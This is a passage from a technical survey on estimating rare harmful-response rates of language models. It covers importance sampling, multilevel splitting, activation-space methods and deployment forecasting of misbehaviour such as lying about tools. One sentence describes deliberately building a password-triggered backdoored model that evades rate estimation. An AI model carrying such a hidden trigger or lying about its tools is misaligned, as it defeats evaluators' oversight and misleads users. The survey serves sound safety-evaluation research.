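p > δp̂.

An estimate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ therefore gives 95% confidence that p is above 10⁻⁶. The bound holds even if the proposal never produces some of the harmful responses, because the average of p̂ is then below p.

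Splitting the samples into five batches usually gives a better lower bound. Each batch's estimate is at least 2p with probability at most one half, so all five are with probability at most 1/32. Half of the smallest batch estimate is then a lower bound on p with about 97% confidence. If the batch estimates are close to each other, this bound is about half of the overall estimate instead of a twentieth.

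Unbiasedness gives no upper bound. An estimator can be far too low in 9,999 runs out of 10,000 and have the right average because it is enormous in the last one. An upper bound requires a limit on the weights. If no harmful response can have a weight above C, dividing the contributions by C puts them between 0 and 1, and the Chernoff formula from direct sampling becomes

n ≥ 3C ln(2/δ)/(ε²p).

With C = 10⁻⁴ and p = 10⁻⁵, estimating p to within 20% at 95% confidence takes about 2,800 samples. But the limit C has to hold for every harmful response the model could give, including those nobody has seen.

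### A proposal that misses most of the harm

Suppose a model's harm rate is 10⁻⁵. In 80% of its harmful responses, the model refuses at first and then complies, and in the other 20% it complies from the first word. The evaluator samples from a proposal, a version of the model that almost never refuses. Half of the proposal's responses comply harmfully from the first word, and these have the same frequencies relative to one another as in the original model. One in 10 million of the proposal's responses starts with a refusal and then complies.

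The evaluator draws 1,000 responses from the proposal. About 500 are harmful, and each has a weight of 4 × 10⁻⁶, which is the model's rate of immediate compliance (2 × 10⁻⁶) divided by the proposal's (0.5). The estimate is about 2 × 10⁻⁶, five times too low. Its apparent standard error is only about 3%, so the usual 95% interval runs from about 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.1 × 10⁻⁶.

The estimator is still unbiased. A response that refuses and then complies has a weight of 80, and the chance that one appears among the 1,000 samples is about 1 in 10,000. If one does appear, the estimate jumps to about 0.08, which is 8,000 times the true rate. These rare jumps account for the missing 8 × 10⁻⁶ in the average. The true χ² is about 6.4 million, so reliably estimating the rate to within 20% would take about 610 million samples from this proposal, compared with 9.6 million by direct sampling.

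The KL threshold also looks too low here. It is about 280,000 samples, but even that many have less than a 3% chance of including a response that refuses and then complies. This is consistent with Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorem, because the log-ratio is either about 16 or about −1, never near its average of 12.5. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a sequence of such problems, p̂/p converges to 1 if and only if P_H(y)/Q(y), divided by n, converges to zero for harmful responses y drawn from the model. In the example, P_H(y)/Q(y) is 8 million for 80% of those responses, so n has to be well above 8 million.

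That condition concerns harmful responses from the model, but the evaluator sees only responses from the proposal, so checks on the sampled weights can fail. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that for any chosen tolerance there is a sample size, the same however bad the proposal is, at which the estimated variance will fall below that tolerance with high probability. The sample size in their proof is extremely large, but they found the same problem in a simulation of the 70% coin, where the estimated standard deviation was misleadingly small over runs of up to a million samples.

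They suggest checking instead that the largest weight is below some share of the total, such as 1%. In the example with the two kinds of compliance, the largest weight is about 0.2% of the total, so the estimate passes this check too. They give a similar counterexample themselves, in which one outcome has half of the target's probability but is rarely drawn from the proposal.

Harmful responses from other sources, such as red-teaming or user reports, provide a more independent check, because the evaluator can compute their weights without waiting for the proposal to produce them. If a known harmful response has a weight of 80 and the sampled ones have weights of 4 × 10⁻⁶, the proposal is undersampling some harmful responses. The evaluator can also try a second proposal built in a different way. If it gives a much higher estimate with consistent batches, the lower bound from that estimate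 holds regardless of the first proposal's estimate.

### Mixing in the model under test

An evaluator can limit the weights by taking some samples from the model. Let U be the unsafe distribution and α the share of responses that come entirely from the model. The proposal is Q = αP + (1 − α)U. For every response y, Q(y) is at least αP(y), so no weight can exceed 1/α. With α = 0.1, the largest possible weight is 10.

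This also limits how much a bad choice of U can increase the error. The relative variance is at most about 1/(αpn), so the evaluator needs no more than about 1/α times as many samples as direct sampling. In the example above, α = 0.1 reduces the number of samples needed from 610 million to about 69 million. But a run of 1,000 samples would still almost certainly give an estimate of 2 × 10⁻⁶.

The evaluator can now also state a valid upper bound on harm that the samples don't contain. If a kind of harm is absent from n samples, its rate under Q is at most about 3/n at 95% confidence, so its rate under the model is at most about 3/(αn), which is 0.03 for 1,000 samples and α = 0.1. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes 30 million samples, of which 3 million come from the model. Direct sampling needs the same 3 million model responses. Mixing therefore makes an upper bound possible, but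 it doesn't reduce the number of model responses needed to rule out harms that the unsafe distribution never produces.

The evaluator can instead mix the two models at every token, drawing each token from α times the model's distribution plus 1 − α times the unsafe model's. The ratio for each token is then at most 1/α, but the ratios multiply, so the bound for a response of T tokens is α^(−T).

| Model's share α | Largest weight, mixing whole responses | Largest weight, mixing each of 20 tokens | Largest weight, mixing each of 100 tokens |
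|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁰⁰ |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 × 10⁶ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 8.2 | 3.8 × 10⁴ |

A limit of 10³⁰ is too large to be useful in a proof, even though responses probably rarely reach it. A response reaches the limit only if the unsafe model gives almost no probability to every token in the response. Once a response has started with a refusal, for example, even the unsafe model may be likely to finish the sentence.

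### Five models and 313 harmful requests

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole responses from the five open-weight models described earlier. For each model, the proposal was a version of that model with its internal activations altered so that it refused less often. They kept the proposal close to the original in two ways, by mixing the two models at every token and by letting the original write everything after a chosen token. Under the second method, those later tokens have a ratio of 1 and leave the weight unchanged, so the limit on the weight depends only on the number of tokens before the switch.

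The proposal has three settings: the strength of the alteration, the mixing share and the switching point. Angell and colleagues chose them with the cross-entropy method, which searches for the settings that minimize the KL divergence between the ideal proposal and the actual one. Because they could not sample from the ideal proposal, they approximated it with weighted harmful responses, drawn under randomly chosen settings on 10% of the requests. They used one proposal per model for all requests. The search can only use harmful responses that some of the candidate settings produce, so it may not account for a kind of harm that they all miss.

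Altering the model more strongly made it produce harmful outputs more often but also moved the proposal further from the original model. At 500 samples per request, the selected settings had a lower mean squared error than every fixed strength tested, for all five models.

In the main experiment, Angell and colleagues drew 1,000 responses from the proposal for each of the 313 StrongREJECT requests and compared the estimates with a baseline of 10,000 direct samples per request. Most estimates agreed closely with the baseline, and the average log-ratio between estimate and baseline shrank faster than it did for direct sampling with the same number of samples. Angell and colleagues report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and that 500 samples can estimate rates around 10⁻⁴.

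The baseline of 10,000 samples is too small to test the method at lower rates. At a rate of 10⁻⁴, it would contain one harmful response on average. A footnote in the paper gives the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for a baseline estimate of 10⁻³, or 10 harmful responses, as 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, but the upper limit is a misprint for 1.8 × 10⁻³. With one harmful response, the upper limit is about 220 times the lower, as in the earlier table.

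The comparison also excludes every request whose baseline is zero, leaving only about 85 of the 313 requests for Phi-4 and about 56 for Olmo-3-7B. The exclusion affects the results near 10⁻⁴. A request with a true rate of 10⁻⁵ has about a 10% chance of producing a harmful response in 10,000 tries. If it does, the baseline is at least 10⁻⁴, and even a perfect importance-sampling estimate will look at least ten times too low.

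The method probably reduces computation by less than it reduces the number of samples. Mixing at every token requires next-token probabilities from both models until the switch, and the search for settings uses additional samples. The method also requires access to the model's weights.

Angell and colleagues also tested less overtly dangerous behavior. They estimated how often Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave sycophantic answers or invented facts when asked 20 leading questions per trait. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer trait, as expected from the factor 1/p in direct sampling.

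Their study of rewording, the source of the xenophobia example, covered 309 of the 313 requests, because Grok-3 refused to paraphrase the other four. Rewording a request often changed its rate by several orders of magnitude. Phi-4's estimated rate for a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender was 5.0 × 10⁻¹², while the riskiest paraphrase had a rate of 1.5 × 10⁻³, about 300 million times as high.

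The ratio of 300 million depends on an estimate of the original question's rate that has no valid upper bound. Markov's inequality supports a rate above 2.5 × 10⁻¹³. Even 10,000 direct samples without a harmful response would show only that the rate is below 3 × 10⁻⁴, so the ratio could be as small as 5. If the proposal missed most of the ways Phi-4 answers the original question harmfully, the true ratio is much smaller.

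Direct sampling gives better evidence that wording matters. For 100 of the requests, Angell and colleagues drew 100 responses to the original and 100 to its riskiest paraphrase. The share of requests with at least one harmful response rose as follows:

| Model | Original wording | Riskiest paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

These figures don't depend on any weights. They cover only the one of 25 paraphrases with the highest estimated rate, so they describe a bad case rather than a typical rewording.

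The method will be harder to apply to reasoning models or long conversations. Angell and colleagues point out that the formula still holds if the weight includes every token of the hidden reasoning, or every turn the model writes. But the weight is then a product of many more ratios, and its logarithm can vary much more between samples.

### Rare tokens with known probabilities

Wu and Hilton tested estimators at rates too low for Angell and colleagues' baseline to measure. All the randomness in their setting comes from the prompts, so importance sampling changes the distribution of prompts. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and tried to estimate up to 256 target-token probabilities for each combination of model and prompt distribution.

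"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares two importance-sampling methods. One of them, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling, keeps the tokens of the prompt independent but makes some of them more likely. It uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token at each position raises the target's logit, and averages these effects over sampled prompts. It then divides each average by a temperature and multiplies the token's original probability by the exponential of the result. It updates the averages after each of 256 batches.

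This method can't represent combinations of tokens, such as a target that becomes likely only when the last two tokens match. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling can, because it upweights whole prompts according to the target's logit. The resulting distribution is too complicated to sample directly, so the samples come from a Markov chain that changes one token at a time. Because the weights require a normalizing constant estimated from the same samples, the final estimate is not exactly unbiased, and the lower bound from Markov's inequality does not strictly apply.

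The other two methods use activation extrapolation, which doesn't require finding a prompt that produces the target. Gaussian Logit Difference measures the gap between the target's logit and the largest logit on random prompts, then extrapolates from a normal distribution to estimate how often the gap would be zero.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition records the activations just before the model computes its logits. It splits each activation into a component along a chosen direction and a remainder, then combines every component with every remainder. The budget of 65,536 prompts gives about 4.3 billion artificial activations. The estimate is the fraction of these that would produce the target. If the two parts are independent and contribute equally to the target, the method needs about 1/√p prompts, or 32,000 for a rate of 10⁻⁹.

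The table gives the average Itakura–Saito loss over the eight prompt distributions, with the best constant again standing in for direct sampling.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Independent Token Gradient | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
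| Metropolis–Hastings | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both importance-sampling methods had a lower average loss than both extrapolation methods at every model size. But even the best result for the four-layer model, a loss of 1.48, is far from precise. An estimate would have that loss if it were 3.8 times too low or about 11 times too high. The best constant estimate had a loss of 2.62, which corresponds to being 5.3 times too low or about 36 times too high.

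No method was best for every distribution. On four-layer models, Metropolis–Hastings did better than the independent-token method for prompts that followed a fixed pattern of examples (0.55 against 2.30, where lower is better) but worse for random Spanish tokens (2.19 against 1.66). Wu and Hilton suggest that Metropolis–Hastings does better on larger models because combinations of tokens matter more there.

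The scores in the table also include the fitted correction from earlier, ax^c + b, except for Gaussian Logit Difference, which has its own formula with fitted constants. Wu and Hilton fitted the constants separately for each method and distribution. To avoid overfitting, they scored each token with constants fitted to all the others, but this still requires the true probabilities of those other tokens.

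This correction can hide the error that matters most for importance sampling. If a method's estimates were always exactly five times too low, as in the example of the missed refusals, setting a = 5 would give it a perfect score, but an evaluator with a new model would report the uncorrected estimate. Wu and Hilton's way of choosing the temperature is easier to copy, because they tuned it on more common tokens, with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, which direct sampling can measure with moderate compute.

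When Wu and Hilton gave Quadratic Logit Decomposition many more samples, its accuracy improved for a while and then leveled off, still worse than importance sampling. They conclude that the limit comes from the method's false assumption of independence rather than from too few samples.

They remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling works only if it can find examples of the behavior. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code that behaves like a random number. Finding an input that produces a particular code is computationally infeasible, so an importance-sampling estimate would almost certainly be zero. Treating the output as random gives a probability of about 2⁻²⁵⁶ without finding an example.

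## Splitting a rare event into a chain of commoner ones

Importance sampling needs a proposal that often produces the harm, and an evaluator may not be able to find one. In multilevel splitting, the evaluator instead defines a series of events, each contained in the one before, that ends with the harm itself. The evaluator then estimates how often a response that falls in one event also falls in the next.

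Suppose a score s(y) measures how close a response y is to being harmful, and y counts as harmful when its score reaches τ. For levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_k = τ, the harm rate is

p = Pr(s ≥ L₁) × Pr(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × Pr(s ≥ L_k | s ≥ L_{k−1}).

This is exact, because a response that reaches one level has also reached every lower one. With suitable levels, a rate of one in a billion is the product of nine probabilities of 0.1, each of which is easy to estimate.

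### Nine levels of one in ten

Suppose the evaluator can draw n independent responses at each level from the model's own distribution, restricted to responses that passed the level before. The fraction that passes the next level has a relative variance of (1 − 0.1)/(0.1n) = 9/n. The errors at different levels are independent, so the relative variance of the product of all nine fractions is

(1 + 9/n)⁹ − 1 ≈ 81/n.

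Splitting achieves a relative standard deviation of 20% (a relative variance of 0.04) with about 2,060 samples per level, or 18,500 in all. Direct sampling needs 25/p = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ responses for the same precision, over a million times as many. For the earlier standard of ±20% at 95% confidence, splitting needs about 70,000 samples and direct sampling needs 96 billion.

The total number of samples grows with the square of the number of levels, because each extra level adds a batch of samples and also requires every batch to be more precise. But the number of levels grows only with log(1/p). At a rate of 10⁻¹², splitting needs 12 levels and about 33,000 samples, while direct sampling needs a thousand times as many as it does at 10⁻⁹. The earlier proof that counting needs a number of samples proportional to 1/p doesn't apply to splitting, because it covers methods whose only information is harm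 labels on the model's ordinary responses. Splitting also uses a score and samples from conditional distributions.

The spacing of the levels has little effect on the total number of samples needed. If each level has conditional probability r, the total is proportional to (1 − r)/(r ln² r), which is lowest near r = 0.2. It is about 10% higher at r = 0.1 and about 35% higher at r = 0.5.

### Where the total-variation error falls

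Suppose the sampler at each level has a total-variation (TV) distance of 0.001 from the right conditional distribution. Each factor of 0.1 can then shift to anything between 0.099 and 0.101. Even if all nine shift the same way, the product stays between about 0.91p and 1.09p, so the sampler adds at most about 9% to the relative error.

An unconditional sampler with the same total-variation distance is useless for estimating a rate this low, because its harm rate could be anything from 0 to slightly over 0.001, a million times p.

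An error of 0.001 has a smaller effect in the chain because it is a fraction of a smaller probability. At the ninth level, the target distribution covers only responses that passed the eighth, which the model produces with a total probability of 10⁻⁸. An error of 0.001 within that distribution corresponds to 10⁻¹¹ of the model's probability, or 1% of p. In an unconditional sampler, the same error can change the probability of a harmful response by as much as 0.001.

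If the samplers may contribute half of the relative error ε, η must therefore be about εr/(2k) at each of the k levels. For ε = 0.2 and nine levels with r = 0.1, that is 0.0011. An unconditional sampler would need an error of about εp/2, which is 10⁻¹⁰.

### From samples to counts and back

This calculation is the core of a general theorem. *Random generation of combinatorial structures from a uniform distribution* (Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani, 1986) proves that a self-reducible problem has an approximation scheme (FPRAS) if and only if it has an approximate sampler (FPAUS). A problem is self-reducible if fixing one part of a solution leaves a smaller problem of the same kind.

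The standard example is counting the matchings, or sets of links with no two sharing an endpoint, in a network. *Counting, Sampling and Integrating* (Jerrum, 2003) shows how to count them using a sampler. The method removes the network's m links one at a time until none is left. The final network has exactly one matching, the empty set, so the number of matchings in the original network is the product of the m factors by which the count shrinks with each removal.

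At least half of the matchings survive each removal, because deleting the link from each matching that contains it gives a distinct matching without it. The algorithm can estimate the surviving fraction by drawing random matchings and counting those without the link. About 75m/ε² samples per link are enough for a relative error of ε with probability at least 3/4, if the sampler's TV distance is at most ε/(6m). Taking the median of about 60 runs raises the probability to 95%. A network with 100 links can have more than 10³⁰ matchings, but one run at ε = 0.2 takes only about 19 million samples and a TV distance of about 0.0003.

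Vigoda (2006), in *Relationship between Counting and Sampling*, describes the reverse process, turning counts into samples. The algorithm considers one link at a time and includes it with probability equal to the share of the remaining matchings that contain it. Exact counts would give a uniformly random matching. If the counts are estimates, each choice's probability is slightly wrong, and these errors multiply over the choices.

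A rejection step removes the accumulated error. The algorithm computes the probability g(N) of building a matching N by multiplying the probabilities of the choices it made. It then keeps N with probability c/g(N) and otherwise starts again, where the constant c is small enough that c/g(N) never exceeds 1. The probability of building and keeping N is g(N) × c/g(N) = c, which is the same for every matching.

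The estimates must still be accurate, or c would be so small that the algorithm rejects almost every attempt. For a network with n nodes, which has at most n² links, Vigoda requires a relative error of at most 1/n³ in each count. More than half of the attempts then succeed. The remaining TV error comes only from the chance that a count is badly wrong or that every attempt fails. Both chances shrink exponentially with extra computation, so the running time depends on η only through log(1/η).

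### Writing a harmful response one token at a time

The harm rate has the same self-reducible structure, because a prompt followed by half a response is just a longer prompt. Let H(s) be the probability that a response which starts with the tokens s ends up harmful. For the empty beginning, H is p. An evaluator who knew H for every beginning could choose each next token t with probability

P(t | s) × H(st)/H(s),

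where P(t | s) is the model's own next-token probability and st is s with t added. Over a whole response, the intermediate values of H cancel. A harmful response y has probability P(y)/p, and a harmless one has probability zero. This is P_H, the ideal proposal for importance sampling.

Suppose a model starts its answer with "Sorry" 99.99% of the time and with "Sure" 0.01% of the time. The answer is harmful with probability 2 × 10⁻⁷ after "Sorry" and 0.008 after "Sure". The harm rate is then about 2 × 10⁻⁷ + 8 × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁻⁶. About 80% of harmful answers start with "Sure", so the sampler should start with "Sure" 80% of the time.

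The estimates of H need small relative error. With an additive error of 0.001, the estimate for "Sorry" could be zero, and the sampler would never produce a response that refuses and then complies. The estimate could also be 0.001, and then over 99.9% of the sampler's responses would start with "Sorry" instead of 20%.

Small relative errors still multiply over a long response. If every estimate of H is within 0.1% of the truth, the probability of any 100-token harmful response is within a factor of about 1.22 of the right value, and the rejection step can keep about 82% of attempts. If the estimates are only within 10%, the factor can reach 500 million, and the rejection step is guaranteed to keep only one in 500 million attempts.

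The reverse direction also works for text. Suppose the evaluator has a sampler of harmful responses and finds that 80% of them start with "Sure". Then p = 0.0001 × H("Sure")/0.8, and the evaluator can find H("Sure") by fixing "Sure" and looking at the next token. Repeating this step until the whole response y is fixed gives p = P(y)/P_H(y), where P(y) comes from the model's token probabilities and P_H(y) is a product of observed fractions.

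### Why no fast method works for every model

The theorem shows that the two tasks are about equally hard, but both may be intractable. Jerrum notes that some counting problems have no efficient solution even when some relative error is allowed. For harm rates, the simplest obstacle is that an estimate with small relative error would reveal whether p is zero.

Suppose a model writes 100 random bits, and the grader labels them harmful if they satisfy every clause of a given logical formula. The harm rate is the number of satisfying settings divided by 2¹⁰⁰. An estimate with relative error below 1 must be zero if the formula has no satisfying setting and positive if it has at least one. A fast method for relative estimates would therefore decide whether a given formula can be satisfied. This problem is NP-complete, so solving it fast would mean solving every problem in NP fast, which most computer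 scientists believe is impossible. Allowing the estimate to be off by a factor of a billion wouldn't help, because it would still have to be zero when the harm rate is zero and positive otherwise.

An additive estimate is easy for the same formula. By Hoeffding's inequality, testing about 18,400 random settings gives an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, whatever the formula. If only one setting in 2¹⁰⁰ satisfies the formula, the estimate will almost certainly be zero, which is well within the allowed error.

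The earlier counting problem from Mitzenmacher and Upfal's textbook avoids this obstacle because a setting has to satisfy only one clause, and such settings are easy to find.

Stockmeyer proved in 1983 that relative estimates are not much harder than deciding whether any setting satisfies the formula. Given a subroutine that solves NP problems, a randomized algorithm can estimate the number of satisfying settings to any relative error ε in time polynomial in the formula's length and 1/ε. One way is to add random parity conditions, such as "bits 3, 17 and 42 have an even sum". Each condition removes about half of the remaining satisfying settings, so the number of conditions needed to remove them all gives a rough count of the original settings. If p is 10⁻⁹ with 100 bits, about 2⁷⁰ settings satisfy the formula, and around 70 conditions remove them.

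This gives the count only to within a constant factor, but the algorithm can reduce the error by joining several copies of the formula, each with its own bits. If the original formula has N satisfying settings, ten joined copies have N^10. Taking the tenth root of the combined count reduces an error of a factor of 8 to a factor of about 1.23.

If NP problems are as hard as most researchers think, the hardness result rules out a fast method that works for every model. It doesn't show that estimating the harm rate of a particular trained model is hard, because the formulas that make the problem difficult may look nothing like what a model learns in training. But someone could build a difficult case on purpose, such as a model that complies only when given a password and stores only the password's hash. The result also doesn't apply to a guarantee with a fixed floor p₀, which direct sampling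 can meet.

### Drawing responses that are almost harmful

The nine-level calculation assumed independent samples from each conditional distribution, and getting them is the main practical difficulty. The last level needs about 2,060 responses that have already passed the eighth, and the model produces one of these per 100 million tries. Collecting them by sampling the model directly would take about 206 billion responses, more than it would take to estimate p the same way.

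Adaptive multilevel splitting makes the samples out of earlier ones:

1. Draw a population of responses from the model and score them.
2. Set the next level so that a chosen share of the population passes.
3. Discard the responses below the level and replace them with copies of the others.
4. Change each copy at random many times, and undo any change that takes it below the level.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches τ, then multiply the shares that passed.

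Step 4 runs a Markov chain whose distribution approaches the right conditional distribution as the number of changes grows. A TV distance of about 0.001 would be close enough in the nine-level example. But the evaluator usually has no proof of how many changes that takes, and the number can be very large if the nearly harmful responses form separate groups.

In the earlier example, the model refuses first and then complies in 80% of its harmful responses. If all the copies at some middle level comply immediately, and small changes cannot turn one kind of response into the other, the final estimate will again be about five times too low. A researcher could not tell from the surviving responses that the other kind is missing.

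### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu applied this procedure to the rare-token benchmark from Wu and Hilton, in which prompts are random and outputting a single target token counts as the harm. Their method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), changes the model's activations (the internal numbers from which it computes its logits) rather than tokens, because replacing even one token can change a text greatly. The score is the target's logit minus the largest other logit, and the model outputs the target when the score is above zero.

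GA-AMLS first records the activations for 65,536 random prompts and transforms them so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Its prior treats each coordinate as an independent draw from a Student-t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than a Gaussian. At each level, 40% of the 2,000 activations pass. Copies of those that pass then take 900 random steps each. The slope of the prior steers these steps toward typical activations.

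Estimating a rate of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 such levels and therefore about 41 million steps. Each step runs only the model's final layer, but the method still takes 300 to 400 times as long per token as Quadratic Logit Decomposition, the activation-extrapolation method described earlier. It takes 3 to 7 times as long as the two importance-sampling methods.

The table gives average Shifted-Power Bregman losses over the eight prompt distributions, at the roughly symmetric setting α = 1.5 and at α = 2, which penalizes underestimates more.

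| α | Layers | GA-AMLS | Quadratic Logit Decomposition | Independent Token Gradient | Metropolis–Hastings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 17.3 | 67.3 | 225 | 456 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 50.8 | 53.7 | 443 | 453 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 27.6 | 47.0 | 707 | 380 |
| 2 | 1 | 670 | 7.9 | 83,800 | 312,000 |
| 2 | 2 | 20,500 | 2,017 | 338,000 | 285,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 4,547 | 857 | 538,000 | 279,000 |

The importance-sampling methods come last here, although they beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition in Wu and Hilton's comparison. The rankings differ mainly because Wu and Hilton scored estimates after a fitted correction, while Parulekar and Liu scored the raw estimates, many of which were zero. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the public code for Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which improved its results.

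GA-AMLS has the lowest loss at α = 1.5, and Quadratic Logit Decomposition has the lowest at α = 2. The ranking changes because Quadratic Logit Decomposition tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, while the errors of GA-AMLS are more balanced but more spread out. An evaluator who needs a forecast would probably prefer GA-AMLS, and one who mainly wants to avoid underestimates would prefer Quadratic Logit Decomposition.

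Even so, a method that tends to overestimate does not guarantee an upper bound. At α = 2, the loss from overestimating a rate of 10⁻⁹ or more is at most about 20, so the average loss of 2,017 for the two-layer model must come from severe underestimates. Most of that average comes from one prompt distribution, random hexadecimal characters. The same distribution explains the near-tie at α = 1.5 for the two-layer model. Without it, the average loss is about 19 for GA-AMLS and 52 for Quadratic Logit Decomposition.

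Noise in the reference rates also affects the comparison. A token with a rate of 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in the reference sample, so its measured rate has a relative standard error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed tokens with fewer than 20 or 50 appearances, GA-AMLS no longer did better for every model at α = 1.5. It still did better on tokens that appeared 50 to 199 times, which have rates of roughly 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

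### The fitted prior

GA-AMLS estimates how often the target would appear if activations followed the prior, but real activations follow a different distribution. The prior is therefore an unconditional sampler, and splitting does not correct its errors. In a single coordinate, the TV distance between a standard Gaussian and a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom is only about 0.06, but a value more than six units from zero is about 900,000 times more likely under the Student-t (about 0.0018, compared with 2 × 10⁻⁹ under the Gaussian).

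Parulekar and Liu tested this dependence on 12 target tokens for each of three prompt distributions, with one run per token on the two-layer model. For hexadecimal prompts, they counted how many estimates were at least 1,000 times too low:

| Prior | Share of estimates at least 1,000 times too low |
|---|---|
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0% |
| Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom (the default) | 8% |
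| Student-t, 10 degrees of freedom | 50% |
| Gaussian | 92% |

The tails get thinner down the table. The choice of prior made much less difference for the other two prompt distributions. A version of the default prior in which all the coordinates tend to be extreme together reduced the 8% to zero, but that is a change of one token out of 12.

Repeating the run doesn't expose this kind of error, because the estimates were consistent from run to run even when they were wrong by orders of magnitude. Across 264 tokens with five runs each, differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance of the log error in any setting. The score also changed freely during the random steps, so Parulekar and Liu attribute the worst underestimates to the prior rather than to chains that were too short. They describe GA-AMLS as a diagnostic, not a certified bound, partly because some activations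 it finds may not correspond to any real prompt.

### Rare completions of a small story model

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) avoid a fitted prior by working with whole completions. They studied TinyStories-8M, which has about 8 million parameters and was trained on simple children's stories. Every 100-token completion started from the same opening about a rhinoceros in a forest, so all the randomness came from decoding. One of their questions was how often the model writes text that is hard to read, which is unwanted in a model of this kind. They measured difficulty with the automated readability index, which rises with word and sentence length.

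Their method replaces hard levels with a gradual bias. For a readability score φ(y) and a bias b, the biased distribution gives each completion a probability proportional to P(y)e^(bφ(y)). A Markov chain samples from it by cutting the current completion at a random point and letting the model write the rest again. The chain accepts the new version with probability

min(1, e^(b(φ(new) − φ(old)))).

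If b is 1 and the new version scores 3 points lower, the chain accepts it about 5% of the time. The model's probabilities cancel out of this formula, so the evaluator only needs a way to make the model continue a partial response, not access to its token probabilities or weights.

Dorman and colleagues increased the strength of the bias in ten stages, starting each stage from completions typical of the one before. They then pooled the samples, added 200,000 unbiased ones and reweighted them all to recover the original distribution. The weights depend on an unknown constant for each bias. Because neighboring biased distributions overlap, the ratio of their constants can be estimated. As with matchings, multiplying the ratios along the chain gives the overall ratio, here between the constants for the strongest bias and the original model.

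With about 400 million generated tokens for each method, the biased samples gave estimates for completions orders of magnitude rarer than any that direct sampling could measure. In the tails, their confidence intervals were also much narrower relative to the estimates. Dorman and colleagues compare this budget with the roughly 10¹⁵ tokens a month that Google reported processing. At that rate, Google would process 400 million tokens in about one second. However, the budget covers only one prompt and one kind of behavior.

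Direct sampling found nothing in the far tails, so it couldn't confirm the estimates there. Doubling the length of the chains changed some of those estimates by almost their full value. Dorman and colleagues conclude that the tail estimates are probably right to within an order of magnitude.

Chains with a strong bias often got stuck. One completion repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times, which counts as one very long word and gives an extreme readability score. Almost any rewrite scores lower, so the chain rejects it. The beginning of a completion is especially hard to change, because the chain rarely cuts there and a cut near the start removes nearly everything that made the score extreme. The researchers discarded the samples for any bias at which parallel chains disagreed too much. Agreement between chains is still weak evidence that they sampled well, since they could all have missed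 the same kind of completion.

Readability suits this method because it varies smoothly. A yes-or-no harm label would give every harmless completion the same score, so the bias could not move the chain closer to harm, and the chain would reach its first harmful completion only by chance. Dorman and colleagues suggest biasing toward a graded substitute, such as the number of words that tend to appear in unsafe text. The reweighting remains correct for any substitute if the chains run long enough. But in a run of practical length, harmful completions that contain none of those words may never appear, and the estimate will then be too low.

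## Forecasting the rate in deployment and checking the forecast

A proof about sampling error applies to responses to a stated distribution of prompts. Before a release, the prompts that the new model will receive don't exist, so no proof can bound how much they will differ from the evaluator's. A developer can instead record a forecast before the release and compare it with the rate observed afterwards. The evidence for this method is the accuracy of its past forecasts, which cover only certain harms, rates and periods.

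### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI's method, Deployment Simulation, replays real conversations. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. Run an automated audit that searches the replies for kinds of misbehavior nobody is tracking yet.
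4. Fix a grader prompt for each kind of misbehavior, count the replies it labels and convert the count into a forecast.
5. After the release, run the same graders on real replies and compare the rates.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The graders looked for 20 categories of misbehavior, including 11 kinds of disallowed content, such as extremism. Most of the others were misaligned behaviors, such as lying about tools.

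The sample leaves out enterprise and API customers, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI train on their data. The forecasts therefore cover only the remaining traffic, where the harm rate could differ from the rate in all traffic.

If the graders label K of N replies harmful, the forecast is (K + ½)/(N + 1). This adjustment, called Jeffreys smoothing, keeps the forecast above zero when K is zero. With 200,000 replies, the forecast is 0.25 per 100,000 if K is zero and 0.75 per 100,000 if K is one. The 95% upper bound on the rate is higher than the forecast, at about 1.5 per 100,000 when K is zero.

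### Error as a factor

The study's main measure is symmetric multiplicative error, which is the larger of the forecast and the observed rate divided by the smaller. A perfect forecast has an error of 1, and forecasts of half and twice the observed rate both have an error of 2. Williams and colleagues chose this measure because they care more about whether a forecast is wrong by a large factor than about the absolute difference, since a large factor changes how many incidents a developer should expect.

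The table shows eight of the 20 categories, in incidents per 100,000 replies.

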